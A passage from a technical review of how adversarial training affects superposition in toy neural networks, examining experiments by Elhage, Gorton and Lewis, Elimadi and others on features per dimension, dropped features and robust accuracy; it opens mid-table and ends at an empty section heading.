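| MNIST | adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ordinary | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

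Accuracy on non-robust features falls sharply, to about chance on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on robust features rises much less, by 7 points on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network already classified 61% of the images correctly. So ordinary networks trained on real images learn more of the robust features than the theorem suggests. The test is also somewhat circular, because "non-robust" here means whatever an ordinary network represents, and an adversarially trained network may do badly on the non-robust images simply because it represents images differently. Accuracy on reconstructed images doesn't show how many features a layer represents or how much they overlap.

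### Purification in a network with room to spare

Purifying a neuron isn't the same as reducing superposition. In the earlier example with a million features, suppose there is one neuron per feature, and let W have one row per neuron and one column per feature. If every neuron is pure, features per dimension and each feature's dimensionality, the measures used for toy autoencoders, are both 1.

Adding the dense mixtures raises the squared length of each column from 1 to 1.02, so features per dimension is 1.02. Any two columns now overlap by about 0.023 in absolute value. This is tiny for a single pair, but each feature overlaps with 999,999 others, so its dimensionality falls to about 0.002. Removing the mixtures therefore hardly changes features per dimension but raises feature dimensionality about 500-fold. The network represents a million features with or without the mixtures, so removing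 them is closer to rearranging features than to dropping or shrinking them.

The hidden layer has room for every feature, so crowding doesn't explain the mixtures either. Allen-Zhu and Li chose orthogonal features partly to show that the mixtures come from gradient descent rather than correlations between features. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves something similar for data that form clusters with orthogonal centres. Each neuron learns an average of several centres, and a small perturbation against that average fools the network. So networks can have substantial interference and be easy to attack without superposition.

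This limits what the theorems can predict for the toy autoencoders. No training method can make the 100 features of Gorton and Lewis orthogonal in 20 dimensions. A network that narrow can remove some avoidable overlap, but beyond that it must have interference, smaller weights or fewer features. The proofs concern wide networks and don't determine which of these outcomes adversarial training would favour. They do show that a gain in robustness is not in itself evidence that a network represents fewer features.

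### A proof in which features disappear

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proves that adversarial training can set the weights on useful features to exactly zero. The model is linear and has no hidden layer, so a shortage of hidden dimensions can't be the cause. It has three classes and six features. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one, as cars and trucks share wheels. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier puts weight w₁ on each class's own feature and w₂ on the shared ones, and the attacker can change every input by up to ε, with ε < μ/2.

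The training loss is the average margin by which the strongest wrong class beats the right one under attack, plus a penalty on large weights. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest at w₂ = 0 above some attack budget, and that w₁ stays positive at every budget they consider.

Working through their loss gives the threshold. Against each rival class, the right class has two advantages: its own feature and the feature it shares with the third class. The attacker reduces each advantage by 2ε per unit of weight. Since the loss counts only the strongest rival, it uses the weaker of the two shared features, whose average is μ − σ/√π. Shared features therefore lower the loss only if

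2ε < μ − σ/√π

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the network drops them once ε exceeds 0.36, but a class's own feature remains worthwhile up to ε = 0.5.

Dropping the shared features makes the classifier less robust. Wei and colleagues also prove that, throughout this range of budgets, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ makes the classifier more likely to be right under attack. A second feature averages out some of the noise, but the training loss rewards only a large average margin. Softer training labels, which give the wrong classes a small share of the target, raise the budget at which the shared features disappear. In this model, the training objective causes the classifier to drop features, and robustness doesn't require dropping them.

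On CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly different classes use the units in a network's last layer, as a sign of shared features. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the similarity score was 25.6 when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%. By the end of training, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy to 42.5%. Ordinary networks scored lower than adversarially trained networks did at peak robust accuracy, so adversarial training seems to first increase the use of shared features and then reduce it. A lower score could mean either that a network has stopped representing a shared feature or that it still represents the feature but gives it less weight in the final decision.

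## How far adversarial training lowers features per dimension in toy autoencoders

The theorems about wide classifiers don't show what adversarial training does to the toy autoencoder, because it is too narrow to give every feature its own direction. Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Elimadi tested this directly, and features per dimension fell in all three experiments. The size of the fall is less certain, because none of them reports it in numbers and the measure can fall for more than one reason.

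### Vulnerability follows features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues measured the more than threefold rise in vulnerability on networks with only ordinary training. They trained the networks on data of different sparsities, then used the analytic attack, which perturbs the input along one row of G = WᵀW, with a budget of 10% of the average input length.

The formulas for unit columns predict a rise of about this size. If the columns spread evenly, an attack of length ε along any row changes the whole output vector before the ReLU by ε times the number of features per dimension. On an empty input with no bias, the ReLU then removes roughly half of the squared change once features overlap. The squared change after the ReLU is ε² without superposition, 2ε² for antipodal pairs and 3ε² for pentagons. These numbers are only a rough guide, because trained pentagons have negative biases that block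 some small attacks.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with the same attack and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension. Superposition began at 1/p ≈ 1.7, and packings denser than pairs appeared at about 1/p = 4. The high correlation is limited evidence that one causes the other, because both quantities rise with sparsity and would correlate strongly even if sparsity affected each separately.

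### The first trial of adversarial training

To save computation, Elhage and colleagues attacked a random feature during adversarial training instead of searching for the most harmful one. Attacks at 80% of the input length eliminated superposition, but they called attacks of that size unreasonably large. They suggested that stronger attacks might work better and did not pursue the experiment further.

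For an input of 100 features at p = 0.1, an 80% attack has a length of about 1.4. No feature can take a value above 1, so such an attack can make an absent feature look fully present.

A rough calculation shows why the attacks had to be so large. Suppose the attacker picks one of the n features at random and the network trains only on attacked inputs. An antipodal pair adds 4ε²/n to the average loss, because the attacker may pick either member and each attack does 2ε² of damage. A network that keeps only one of the two features adds ε²/n. If features are sparse, dropping the other one adds about p/3 to the clean loss, so dropping is worthwhile when

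3ε²/n > p/3, or ε² > np/9

The typical squared input length is np/3. Both n and p cancel, and the attack must exceed about 58% of the input length.

If the weights can also shrink, a pair of features with shorter columns always has a lower loss in this approximation than a single feature with its own best column length. Features per dimension still falls to 1, at an attack of about 71% of the input length, but the network represents both features throughout. So a score of 1 after training against very large attacks would not prove that superposition had gone. Elhage and colleagues don't say whether their networks dropped features or shrank them.

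### Thirty densities and a smaller attack

Gorton and Lewis's toy experiments focus on adversarial training. They trained 30 of their autoencoders on data with 100 equally important features. The density p, the probability that a feature is active, ranges from 1.0 to 0.1 and is about 8% lower for each successive network. By their transition points, about seven of the networks have no superposition, eleven store features mostly as antipodal pairs, and twelve pack them more densely.

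They then trained new networks over the same range of densities, using the loss that weights clean and attacked inputs equally. Each network trained for 150,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, with attacks generated by their one-step method at the usual 10% budget.

At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis plot the fall but don't state its size. The closest they come to a figure is for one pair of networks, where the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. If that average is of squared overlaps between evenly spread unit columns, it would match a fall from 2.5 features per dimension to about 2, a loss of one in five.

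Two other results complicate the link between superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability dips at antipodal pairs, and the robust networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others with the same total number of features.

That conjecture is plausible, because the triangles and pairs compared earlier differ in this way. But the comparison behind it is confounded, because adversarial training lowers features per dimension at each sparsity. A robust network with as many features per dimension as an ordinary one must have trained on sparser data, and therefore with a smaller attack budget.

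### What changes along with sparsity

Gorton and Lewis vary sparsity to control superposition, but this also changes the task and the attack. As p falls from 1 to 0.1, the number of active features falls from 100 to about 10. The average input length falls from about 5.8 to 1.8, and the attack budget falls with it, from 0.58 to 0.18. The clean loss also changes, because sparse features are easier to reconstruct and ignoring them adds less to the loss.

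They recognise part of this problem. With fewer active features, fewer ReLUs let a gradient through, so they expect sparse networks to look more robust than they are, which would make the experiment understate the effect of superposition. That argument is sound for gradient attacks. Whether the overall bias is in the same direction depends on how they compute vulnerability, which they describe only as relative to the network with the densest data. Raw added error, for example, would shrink with the square of the budget, which is about ten times smaller at p = 0.1 than at p = 1.

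Comparing ordinary and adversarial training at the same sparsity avoids this problem because the clean data is of the same kind for both networks. This comparison is the stronger half of the evidence. It shows how adversarial training affects features per dimension, though a network made robust by another method might behave differently.

Changing the width of the bottleneck also varies superposition while keeping sparsity fixed. Stevinson and colleagues do this in classifiers, training five networks per setting from different random initializations and attacking each with 50 gradient steps from five starting points.

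### The attack, the target and the length of training

A single gradient step is a weak attack in most networks, and in an autoencoder it has an additional problem. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is zero on any input that the network reconstructs perfectly, even if every ReLU is on. Gorton and Lewis avoid this by adding noise before the step. When the columns are evenly spread and there is no ReLU, one step from a noisy start finds the most damaging direction.

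The ReLU makes the attack weaker. If a negative bias holds an output so far below zero that a little noise won't switch it on, the gradient through that output is zero, even though a full-sized attack might have switched it on. Negative biases are typical of the densest packings, so the attack probably understates vulnerability most in the sparsest data. During adversarial training, a network could also learn biases that prevent the attack from detecting these outputs, which could account for some of the robustness beyond what superposition predicts. Running a multi-step attack with several starting points on the finished networks would help to settle this.

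It is also unclear whether the network must reconstruct the clean input or the perturbed one, because Gorton and Lewis write the attacked loss only as L(x_adv). If the target moved with the attack, a network could copy the perturbation without penalty, and dropping a feature would no longer protect the network, because the attacker could change that feature's target. In the earlier two-feature calculation at p = 0.1, a moving target raises the budget above which dropping a feature is better from 0.16 to about 0.22, so it would weaken the incentive to drop features but not remove it. Elimadi states that his target is the clean input, and features per dimension fell in his experiment too.

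A more serious gap is that Gorton and Lewis don't say how long they trained the ordinary networks. They trained the adversarial networks for 150,000 steps and explain that adversarial training usually runs longer than ordinary training. If the ordinary networks trained for much less time, that could account for part of the difference in features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that features in these networks jump between arrangements during training, with sudden drops in the loss, so a network stopped early may hold a different number of features. Training the ordinary networks for 150,000 steps as well would remove this doubt.

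Gorton and Lewis also report no repeat runs from different random starts. Repeats matter because gradient descent often gets stuck in a poor arrangement of features. For one of their small experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per setting, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The 30 densities partly make up for the missing repeats, because networks at neighbouring densities train on almost the same data, and a fall along the whole curve is unlikely to be due to chance.

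### A replication with different data

Elimadi used the same network size, loss and attack as Gorton and Lewis, and trained networks at sparsities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. Features per dimension was lower after adversarial training at all four, and the gap widened with sparsity. He also plotted "representational power", which fell in the same way. This is not independent evidence, because representational power is the squared Frobenius norm of W, which equals features per dimension multiplied by 20.

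His data differ from those of Gorton and Lewis because he draws a number between 0 and 1 for each feature and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity S. An active feature at S = 0.9 therefore always lies between 0.9 and 1, whereas in the other experiments it can take any value from 0 to 1. This makes his input vectors longer, so a 10% budget at p = 0.1 is about 0.30 instead of 0.18.

Features that are nearly on or off also interfere more when two are active at once. In the two-feature comparison, an antipodal pair has a lower clean loss than a single feature only when p is below about 0.37, compared with 0.57 for the usual data. This roughly fits his remark that sparsity is too low to encourage superposition at S = 0.7 and below. The fall appears with both kinds of data, so it is less likely to depend on the exact distribution of feature values.

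Elimadi chose the four sparsities because the adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features there, so they are not a representative sample. He excluded sparsities of 0.7 and below, where networks drop most features under either kind of training, and of 0.98 and above, where they represent all the features. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the measure can't exceed 5 features per dimension if the columns have unit length, so the networks can differ little once both reach that limit.

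| | Elhage and colleagues | Gorton and Lewis | Elimadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data density p | not stated | 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 |
| Values of active features | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | S to 1 |
| Training attack | analytic, on one random feature | noise, then one gradient step | noise, then one gradient step |
| Attack size | up to 80% of input length | 10% | 10% |
| Features per dimension | lower; superposition gone at 80% | lower at a given sparsity | lower at all four sparsities |
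| Size of the fall in numbers | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Clean loss after adversarial training | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The large gap between the 80% and 10% attacks fits the earlier estimate that small attacks should thin out the densest packings and leave most pairs in place. The estimate also predicts that the fall in Gorton and Lewis's data is concentrated above 1/p ≈ 4. They do not report how the fall varies with density, so this prediction is untested.

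### Whether the measure counts features

All three experiments calculate features per dimension from the squared Frobenius norm of W, so anything that changes the size of the weights also changes the result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* criticises the measure for this reason and notes that Elhage and colleagues did not intend it for general use. For example, doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU classifier without biases doubles every output and leaves each predicted class the same. The network still represents the same features, but the measured features per dimension quadruple.

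The objection doesn't carry over directly to the toy autoencoder, because the network uses the same matrix W to compress the input and to rebuild it. Multiplying W by √2 doubles the output, so a feature of strength 0.5 would come back as 1.0. The average error would be as large as if the network always output zero for that feature. The loss therefore keeps the columns of W for represented features close to length 1 in ordinary training.

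*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also reports that, across 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the measure correlated at 0.99 with the amount of superposition visible in the weights. It failed on the weights of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's activity into individual features, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the correct values were between 1 and 4. The measure is therefore suitable for toy autoencoders but not for networks whose features aren't known in advance.

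That test used only ordinary training, so a narrower version of the objection remains. The shared matrix prevents the weights from changing size without affecting the reconstruction, but adversarial training favors shorter columns, as in the earlier two-feature calculation.

A pentagon of five features in two dimensions scores 3.6 if the columns have a squared length of 1.45, which offsets a bias of −0.45, and 2.5 if they have length 1. Adversarial training could lower the score from 3.6 to 2.5 without dropping any features, and the difference would look like a loss of more than two features.

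Feature dimensionality is a better measure here because it doesn't change when all the columns shrink by the same factor. In the earlier example, where the score falls from 2 to 1, forty shrunken features in antipodal pairs would each still have a dimensionality of 1/2, while twenty surviving features, each with its own dimension, would have a dimensionality of 1.

The clean loss would help too, and it is the most important omission in these experiments because it measures how much reconstruction accuracy the network lost. Suppose 20 dimensions hold 20 antipodal pairs at p = 0.1, and features per dimension falls from 2 to 1.9. The clean loss rises by about 0.055 if the network dropped two features, but by only about 0.005 if it kept all forty and shrank them slightly. Only the lengths of the individual columns show which happened.

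## Features dropped, shrunk or rearranged in toy autoencoders

Gorton and Lewis examined how the columns of W overlap, which can show whether adversarially trained networks rearrange their features. Elimadi counted the columns whose length falls to nearly zero. His counts are the best evidence that whole features disappear, but his explanation of why is weaker.

### Half the interference, much the same arrangement

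Gorton and Lewis plotted every entry of WᵀW as a heatmap for one ordinary network and one adversarially trained network. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps between different features, and their average was about twice as large in the ordinary network. They also drew each network as a graph, with one node per feature and a line between features i and j whose thickness depends on (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)². An antipodal pair appears as two nodes joined by a thick line, and a pentagon appears as a cluster of five nodes.

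On these graphs, Gorton and Lewis highlighted the features that a single input involves. In the ordinary network, a clean input involved a few features with little interference between them, while an attacked input involved many interfering features. In the robust network, clean and attacked inputs both involved only a few. They suggest that adversarial training "reorganized" the geometry to prevent attacks that exploit interference.

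Interference can halve without the features being reorganised. Suppose the ordinary network represents 50 features as unit columns spread evenly over 20 dimensions, and the average is taken over squared overlaps, as in the graphs (Gorton and Lewis don't say which average they used). Two quite different changes would then halve the interference.

| | Features represented | Column length | Features per dimension | Feature dimensionality |
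|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Drop 11 features, spread the rest evenly | 39 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Keep all 50 and shrink every column | 50 | 0.84 | 1.77 | 0.40 |

Rearranging the 50 columns at their original length would not lower the average, because evenly spread unit columns already have the smallest possible total squared overlap. The heatmaps are therefore evidence of fewer features or shorter columns, unless the ordinary network had packed its features inefficiently. They show only one network of each kind, and Gorton and Lewis don't say whether the two were trained on equally sparse data.

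Their other comparison holds sparsity fixed. They placed all the networks on a line by features per dimension and connected each ordinary network to the robust one trained at the same sparsity. The robust networks had less superposition but "strikingly similar" geometries, which fits poorly with the idea of a reorganisation. This comparison is the better evidence of the two because it covers more networks, but it relies on visual inspection of graphs of selected networks, without a numerical measure of similarity.

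If the similarity is real, it is evidence for shrinking rather than dropping. Shrinking every column by the same factor makes all the lines thinner but leaves the pattern unchanged, whereas dropping a feature usually disturbs its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues showed this disturbance in an experiment without attacks. They trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, which the networks arranged in a pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other features first moved towards it, deforming the pentagon. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the fifth column went to zero.

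A network that lost a fifth of its features from pentagons should end up with visibly more pairs. But if most of its features were already in pairs, losing one member of a few pairs would leave most of the graph unchanged. That case would look the same as mild shrinking in the graphs.

### More columns near zero

Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. When a feature is active on its own, its output is the input times the squared column length, so a column of length 0.01 returns only a ten-thousandth of the feature's value. The features he counts as dropped are therefore effectively absent, but some he counts as represented may be barely reconstructed, since a column of length 0.1 returns only 1% of the value.

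In his first experiment, all features had the same distribution and importance. At all four sparsities, from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. This is the most direct evidence from a toy autoencoder experiment that adversarial training removes features.

It is unclear how general the effect is, because Elimadi selected the sparsities where it appears. He also trained only one network of each kind per sparsity, so his results don't show how much the counts vary between random starts.

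His results could also show whether dropped features account for the whole fall in features per dimension. He plots the number of dropped features and the squared Frobenius norm of W but doesn't compare them. If the robust network dropped ten more features and its squared norm was about ten lower, the remaining columns would have kept their length. If the squared norm was lower by more than that, the remaining columns would also have shrunk, and if by less, they would have grown.

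Elimadi attributes the extra dropping to distinct classes of features rather than to the usual trade-off between a feature's benefit and its interference. This experiment can't support that explanation because it has only one class. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attack budget of about 0.30 is far below the value of any active feature, so the attacker can't erase any of them. The features are interchangeable, so which ones disappear presumably depends on the random starting weights. Crowding is more likely the reason for the extra dropping, since sharing dimensions increases the loss more when an attacker can exploit the overlaps.

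### Thirty strong features and seventy weak ones

To find out which features a network gives up, Elimadi built data with 100 features. He multiplied the values of 30 features, picked at random, by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. He calls the strong features robust and the weak ones non-robust, a distinction that comes from Ilyas and colleagues and from Li and Li. He acknowledges that his version only approximates theirs, because his networks reconstruct their inputs and have no labels to predict.

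The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of the four sparsities. The ordinary networks dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90. The robust networks were still in superposition because they kept 30 features in 20 dimensions, or 1.5 features per dimension if the surviving columns had length 1.

Adversarial training can remove many features entirely, and it doesn't remove them at random. It is less clear which property of the weak features caused their removal, because a factor of 0.2 changes more than one property.

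One of these is the size of a feature relative to the attack. Elimadi sets the budget at 10% of the average length of the input vectors, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. The budget can be calculated from his published data generator. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 5.7, so the average length is about 9.4 and the budget about 0.94. Weak features never exceed 0.2, so the attacker can erase any of them, or make an absent one appear at almost five times its maximum strength. At a sparsity of 0.78, the budget is about 1.35, nearly seven times a weak feature's maximum.

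Scaling also changes how much a feature affects the loss. Strong features are 30 times as large as weak ones (6.0 versus 0.2), and squared error grows with the square of the values, so representing a strong feature reduces the loss 900 times as much. Ignoring a single strong feature adds about 2.9 to the clean loss, compared with 0.23 for ignoring all 70 weak features.

| At a sparsity of 0.9 | Strong feature | Weak feature |
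|---|---|---|
| Value when active | 5.4 to 6.0 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Clean loss from dropping one | 2.9 | 0.003 |
| Largest error the attack can add to its output, squared (unit column, no overlap) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Budget above which a lone feature isn't worth representing | about 5.7 | about 0.19 |

The last row comes from a result in linear regression. Ribeiro proves that adversarial training sets every weight to exactly zero once the attack radius reaches

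‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where X holds the training inputs and y the training targets, and the norm in the numerator matches the one that limits the attack. A linear model that reconstructs one feature from itself, with a bias that supplies the average, is the simplest case. The threshold then equals the feature's variance divided by its mean absolute deviation. For a feature that is either off or close to one fixed value, this is about half that value. Elimadi's loss gives half its weight to clean inputs, which doubles the threshold, so the network should drop a lone feature once the budget exceeds roughly the feature's active value.

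Even allowing for the ReLU, the network does better to output the average than to respond to weak features. If it responded to a weak feature of 0.19 at all, it would also have to respond to an attack of 0.94 on an absent one.

The same rule explains why the number stays at 70 at every sparsity. Across the four settings, the budget ranges from about 0.94 to 1.35, while the threshold stays near 0.2 for weak features and above 5 for strong ones, so the budget is always well between the two. The chosen amplitudes would therefore keep the number constant in any case, though Elimadi takes this constancy as a sign that the weak features directly obstruct the goal of adversarial training.

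### Weak, or merely unimportant?

Because value and vulnerability change together in these data, the result could also simply mean that networks drop the least important features first when attacks increase the loss from representing features. Amplitude acts much like the importance weights in the toy autoencoder's loss, and even ordinary networks leave out the least important features when the data are dense.

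The ratio of 900 is extreme by the standard of the quadratic model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. In that model, a feature that is nearly on or off and active 10% of the time gets a share of a dimension only if its importance is at least about 0.28 times the level needed for a full dimension. With 30 strong features competing for 20 dimensions, the 70 weak ones would fall short of that threshold by a factor of more than 300, so the optimal network would not represent any of them even without attacks.

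The ReLU autoencoder is different because its ordinary version dropped none of the weak features at the two highest sparsities. Low importance alone was not enough to remove them completely, so the attacks made a difference. But the threshold for dropping a feature is so strict that some of these features may have had very short columns even in the ordinary networks. Their lengths there would show how much adversarial training removed.

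The attack may have removed the weak features because it could overwhelm them, as Elimadi argues. Or it may have increased the loss from sharing dimensions, so that the network dropped the features that reduced the loss least. Weighting the weak features' squared errors 900 times as heavily would distinguish these explanations, because the weak features would then matter as much as the strong ones but be as easy to overwhelm as before. For a lone feature, the weight multiplies the benefit of representing it and the damage from attacks equally, so the threshold doesn't move, and the weak features should still disappear if Elimadi is right. If they survived while strong features were dropped, importance would be the better explanation.

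Varying the amplitude would also be useful. Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the two groups and chose the values partly to keep training numerically stable. At 6.0 and 0.2, the outcome is nearly predetermined. Features with active values close to the attack budget would be a more demanding test, because crowding in the layer could then change the outcome.

Elimadi's weak features also differ from the non-robust feature in Li and Li's theorem, which appears in many places in the image and is very useful on clean data. He imitates this by making the weak features more numerous, but together they account for only about 0.3% of the variance in his data. A network that drops them loses almost nothing on clean inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that are both useful and easy to attack.

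### The two proposed reasons

Elimadi offers two reasons why adversarial training removes non-robust features. He calls them direct loss inflation and costly interference.

Direct loss inflation is the argument that, because the target stays clean, every feature the attacker disturbs adds to the loss until the network drops it. On its own, this argument wrongly predicts that the network will drop strong features, since the attacker can also shift those by 0.94, but the network keeps all of them. Whether the network drops a feature depends on whether the error from an attack is larger than the error from never representing the feature. An attack can add 0.88 to the squared error of a lone feature, whether weak or strong, while dropping the feature adds 0.003 if it is weak and 2.9 if it is strong. With this comparison added, the argument explains the experiment on strong and weak features well,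 but not the one with interchangeable features. There, an attack can add only about 0.09 to the squared error of a lone feature, and dropping the feature adds about 0.08 on both clean and attacked inputs. Since the attacked inputs carry only half the weight, a lone feature is worth keeping.

Elimadi measured interference using only the directions of the columns. He scaled every column to length 1, added up each feature's overlaps with all the others, and averaged the totals separately for kept and dropped features. In the robust networks, the average was close to −1 for kept features and higher for dropped features, which he puts between 0 and 2. He reads −1 as a sign of antipodal pairs and concludes that the network discards the features whose interference does the most harm.

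A feature's overlaps with the other features total −1 whenever the unit columns sum to zero, because they must cancel its overlap of 1 with itself. This holds for antipodal pairs and for the regular pentagon, where each feature has four overlaps. It also holds for the triangle that Shi and colleagues describe, where each feature has two overlaps of −1/2.

Ordinary training also favours such balanced arrangements. Elhage and colleagues argue that, when features are equally important and equally sparse, the best input direction to ignore is the one in which all features are equally active. If W maps this direction to zero, its columns sum to zero, so totals near −1 for kept features would be expected even without attacks. Elimadi reports the totals only for adversarially trained networks, so his results don't show that the attacks produced them.

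The totals for dropped features are even less informative. A dropped column is shorter than 0.01, and its direction is whatever remained when it shrank. Scaling it up to length 1 gives that leftover direction the same weight as a real feature. If 70 leftover directions were random in 20 dimensions and the kept columns summed to zero, the dropped features would have an average total of about 0, give or take 0.3, while the kept features would still average −1. So a gap of about 1 between the groups would appear even if interference had no effect on which features were dropped.

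Totals near 2 would require many of the leftover columns to point in similar directions. That could happen if similar gradients shrank many columns together, but those columns would still barely affect any output, because a column shorter than 0.01 overlaps with a unit column by less than 0.01. Feature dimensionality would avoid the problem because it is near zero for a dropped feature.

The printed formula also contains a mistake. Elimadi defines the interference matrix as WWᵀ, which is 20 by 20 for his matrix and compares hidden dimensions with one another. Comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. The printed formula would give 20 totals, which could not be matched to 100 kept or dropped features. The mistake is probably in the write-up, because with evenly spread columns WᵀW would give totals near −1, while the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ would all be zero. The paper includes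 the code that generates the data but not the code for this calculation.

Interference may still matter for the weak features in a way the totals don't capture. Suppose a weak and a strong feature overlap by 0.05. An active strong feature then adds about 0.29 to the weak feature's output, which is more than the weak feature's entire range, while an active weak feature adds only 0.01 to the strong feature's output. A weak feature can therefore share dimensions with strong ones only if their overlaps are close to zero or negative, and 20 dimensions holding 30 strong features leave little room for that. Testing whether features are dropped because their directions add too much to the loss would require measuring those directions while the columns still have their full length, for instance by continuing adversarial training from an ordinary network and recording which features disappear.

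### Which changes the experiments establish

Dropping is the only one of the three responses that an experiment has measured directly. The strict threshold leaves no doubt that Elimadi's networks lose entire columns. The finding covers one network size, one attack budget relative to the input and four selected sparsities. The data with two amplitudes show just as clearly which features are lost, but not whether the network drops them because they are fragile or because they are unimportant.

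There is no evidence that adversarial training makes the surviving features more orthogonal. Features with totals near −1 overlap substantially with others, and antipodal features overlap as much as two features can. Fewer or shorter columns would explain the lower interference in Gorton and Lewis's heatmaps, and the arrangement appears to change little in their geometry graphs. Nobody has compared feature dimensionalities before and after adversarial training, so networks may still replace dense clusters with slightly less vulnerable ones that have the same number of features.

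Whether adversarial training shrinks the columns is untested, and with Elimadi's data they might grow instead. In a network without biases, shorter columns reduce the damage from attacks. With a bias, longer columns can do better when features are nearly on or off. For example, a strong feature might have a dimension to itself, a column of length 1.09 and a bias of −1.1. On clean inputs, the network reconstructs it almost exactly, because 1.2 × 5.7 − 1.1 is about 5.7. If the feature is absent, the attack raises the value before the bias by at most 1.1, so the bias keeps the output at zero. With a column of length 1 and no bias, the attack would raise the output by the full 0.94.

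If columns lengthen in this way, features per dimension would fall by less than the number of features dropped. In Gorton and Lewis's experiments, features can take any value from 0 to 1, so a large negative bias would also suppress small values, making shorter columns more plausible. The same fall in features per dimension could therefore mean fewer lost features in their networks than in Elimadi's.

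## Crowding and width separated in toy classifiers

In the autoencoder experiments, superposition changed along with the sparsity of the data or the method of training. Stevinson and colleagues (ICML 2026) set the amount of superposition directly by training small classifiers with a chosen number of classes and a bottleneck of a chosen width. Their experiments test whether a network becomes harder to attack when its features have more room, but they used no adversarial training, so they can't show what it does to features.

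### Picking the largest class

Each of the k classes has one or more input numbers of its own, with the same kind of sparse random values as in the toy autoencoder. The correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum, so Stevinson and colleagues call this an argmax task. The network, which has no ReLU, compresses the input into m hidden values, computes one score per class from them, and predicts the class with the highest score. In the trained networks, the matrix that computes the scores was the transpose of the one that compresses the input, as in the toy autoencoder, so each class has a single direction.

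The measure of crowding is the number of classes per dimension, k/m. When it equals 1, every class can have a dimension to itself.

A classifier can tolerate slightly more crowding than that without losing accuracy. Its prediction depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when the same amount is subtracted from every score. With three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each score becomes 1.5 times the class's own value minus a term that is the same for all three. In a bottleneck of width 2, the networks of Stevinson and colleagues were 100% accurate on three classes at every density they tried. With four classes, accuracy was 67% when every input number was active and 100% when only 2% of them were. With eight, it rose from 30% to 97%. So beyond k = m + 1, the classifier depends on sparsity just as the autoencoder does.

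The attacker takes repeated gradient steps, with a budget of 0.2 in the main comparison. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's prediction without changing the correct answer. Without this rule, the attacker could succeed by making another class's numbers the largest, even though the network's new prediction would be correct.

This rule makes it hard to compare different budgets. In an earlier draft of the work, four classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 88.1% at a budget of 0.1 and 99.4% at 0.5. A larger budget can't make an attacker weaker, so many of the larger attacks probably changed the correct answer as well. Comparisons of different networks at the same budget are less affected.

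### Robust accuracy falls with crowding

Robust accuracy fell as Stevinson and colleagues added classes. At width 2, it fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. At width 5, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. An independent team repeated the experiment in summer 2026 and found the same steady fall at both widths, though two of the eight figures differ from the originals by more than 15 percentage points.

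| Classes per dimension (k/m) | Width 2, original | Width 2, replication | Width 2, calculated | Width 5, original | Width 5, replication | Width 5, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 60% | 87.2% | 70.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 31% | 59.0% | 50.6% | about 45% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 0% | 33.5% | 30.1% | roughly 20% or more |

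The calculated columns come from a simplified case with one input number per class, only one class active, and class directions of equal length spread as evenly as possible. Let x be the active class's value and c the overlap between its direction and the nearest other direction, both of length 1. The active class then leads its nearest rival by x(1 − c). An attack of length ε narrows that lead by at most ε√(k/m) × √(2(1 − c)), so the smallest attack that changes the prediction has length

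ε = x √((1 − c)/2) / √(k/m)

Four classes in a plane form a square, so neighbouring directions have overlap c = 0 and an attack must have length at least 0.5x to succeed. A budget of 0.2 is therefore enough whenever x is below 0.4, which leaves 60% of inputs safe if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six classes form a hexagon, and 31% of inputs are safe. With eight classes, c is 0.71 and no input is safe.

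These figures are rough because real inputs often have several active classes and trained networks don't spread their directions perfectly. They also assume the attacker can push inactive inputs below zero. Without that assumption, the calculated values at width 2 are 65%, 47% and 23%, which are close to the replication's results for three and four classes per dimension. The simplified case accounts for most of the fall without any difference in training.

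### Why the replication differs

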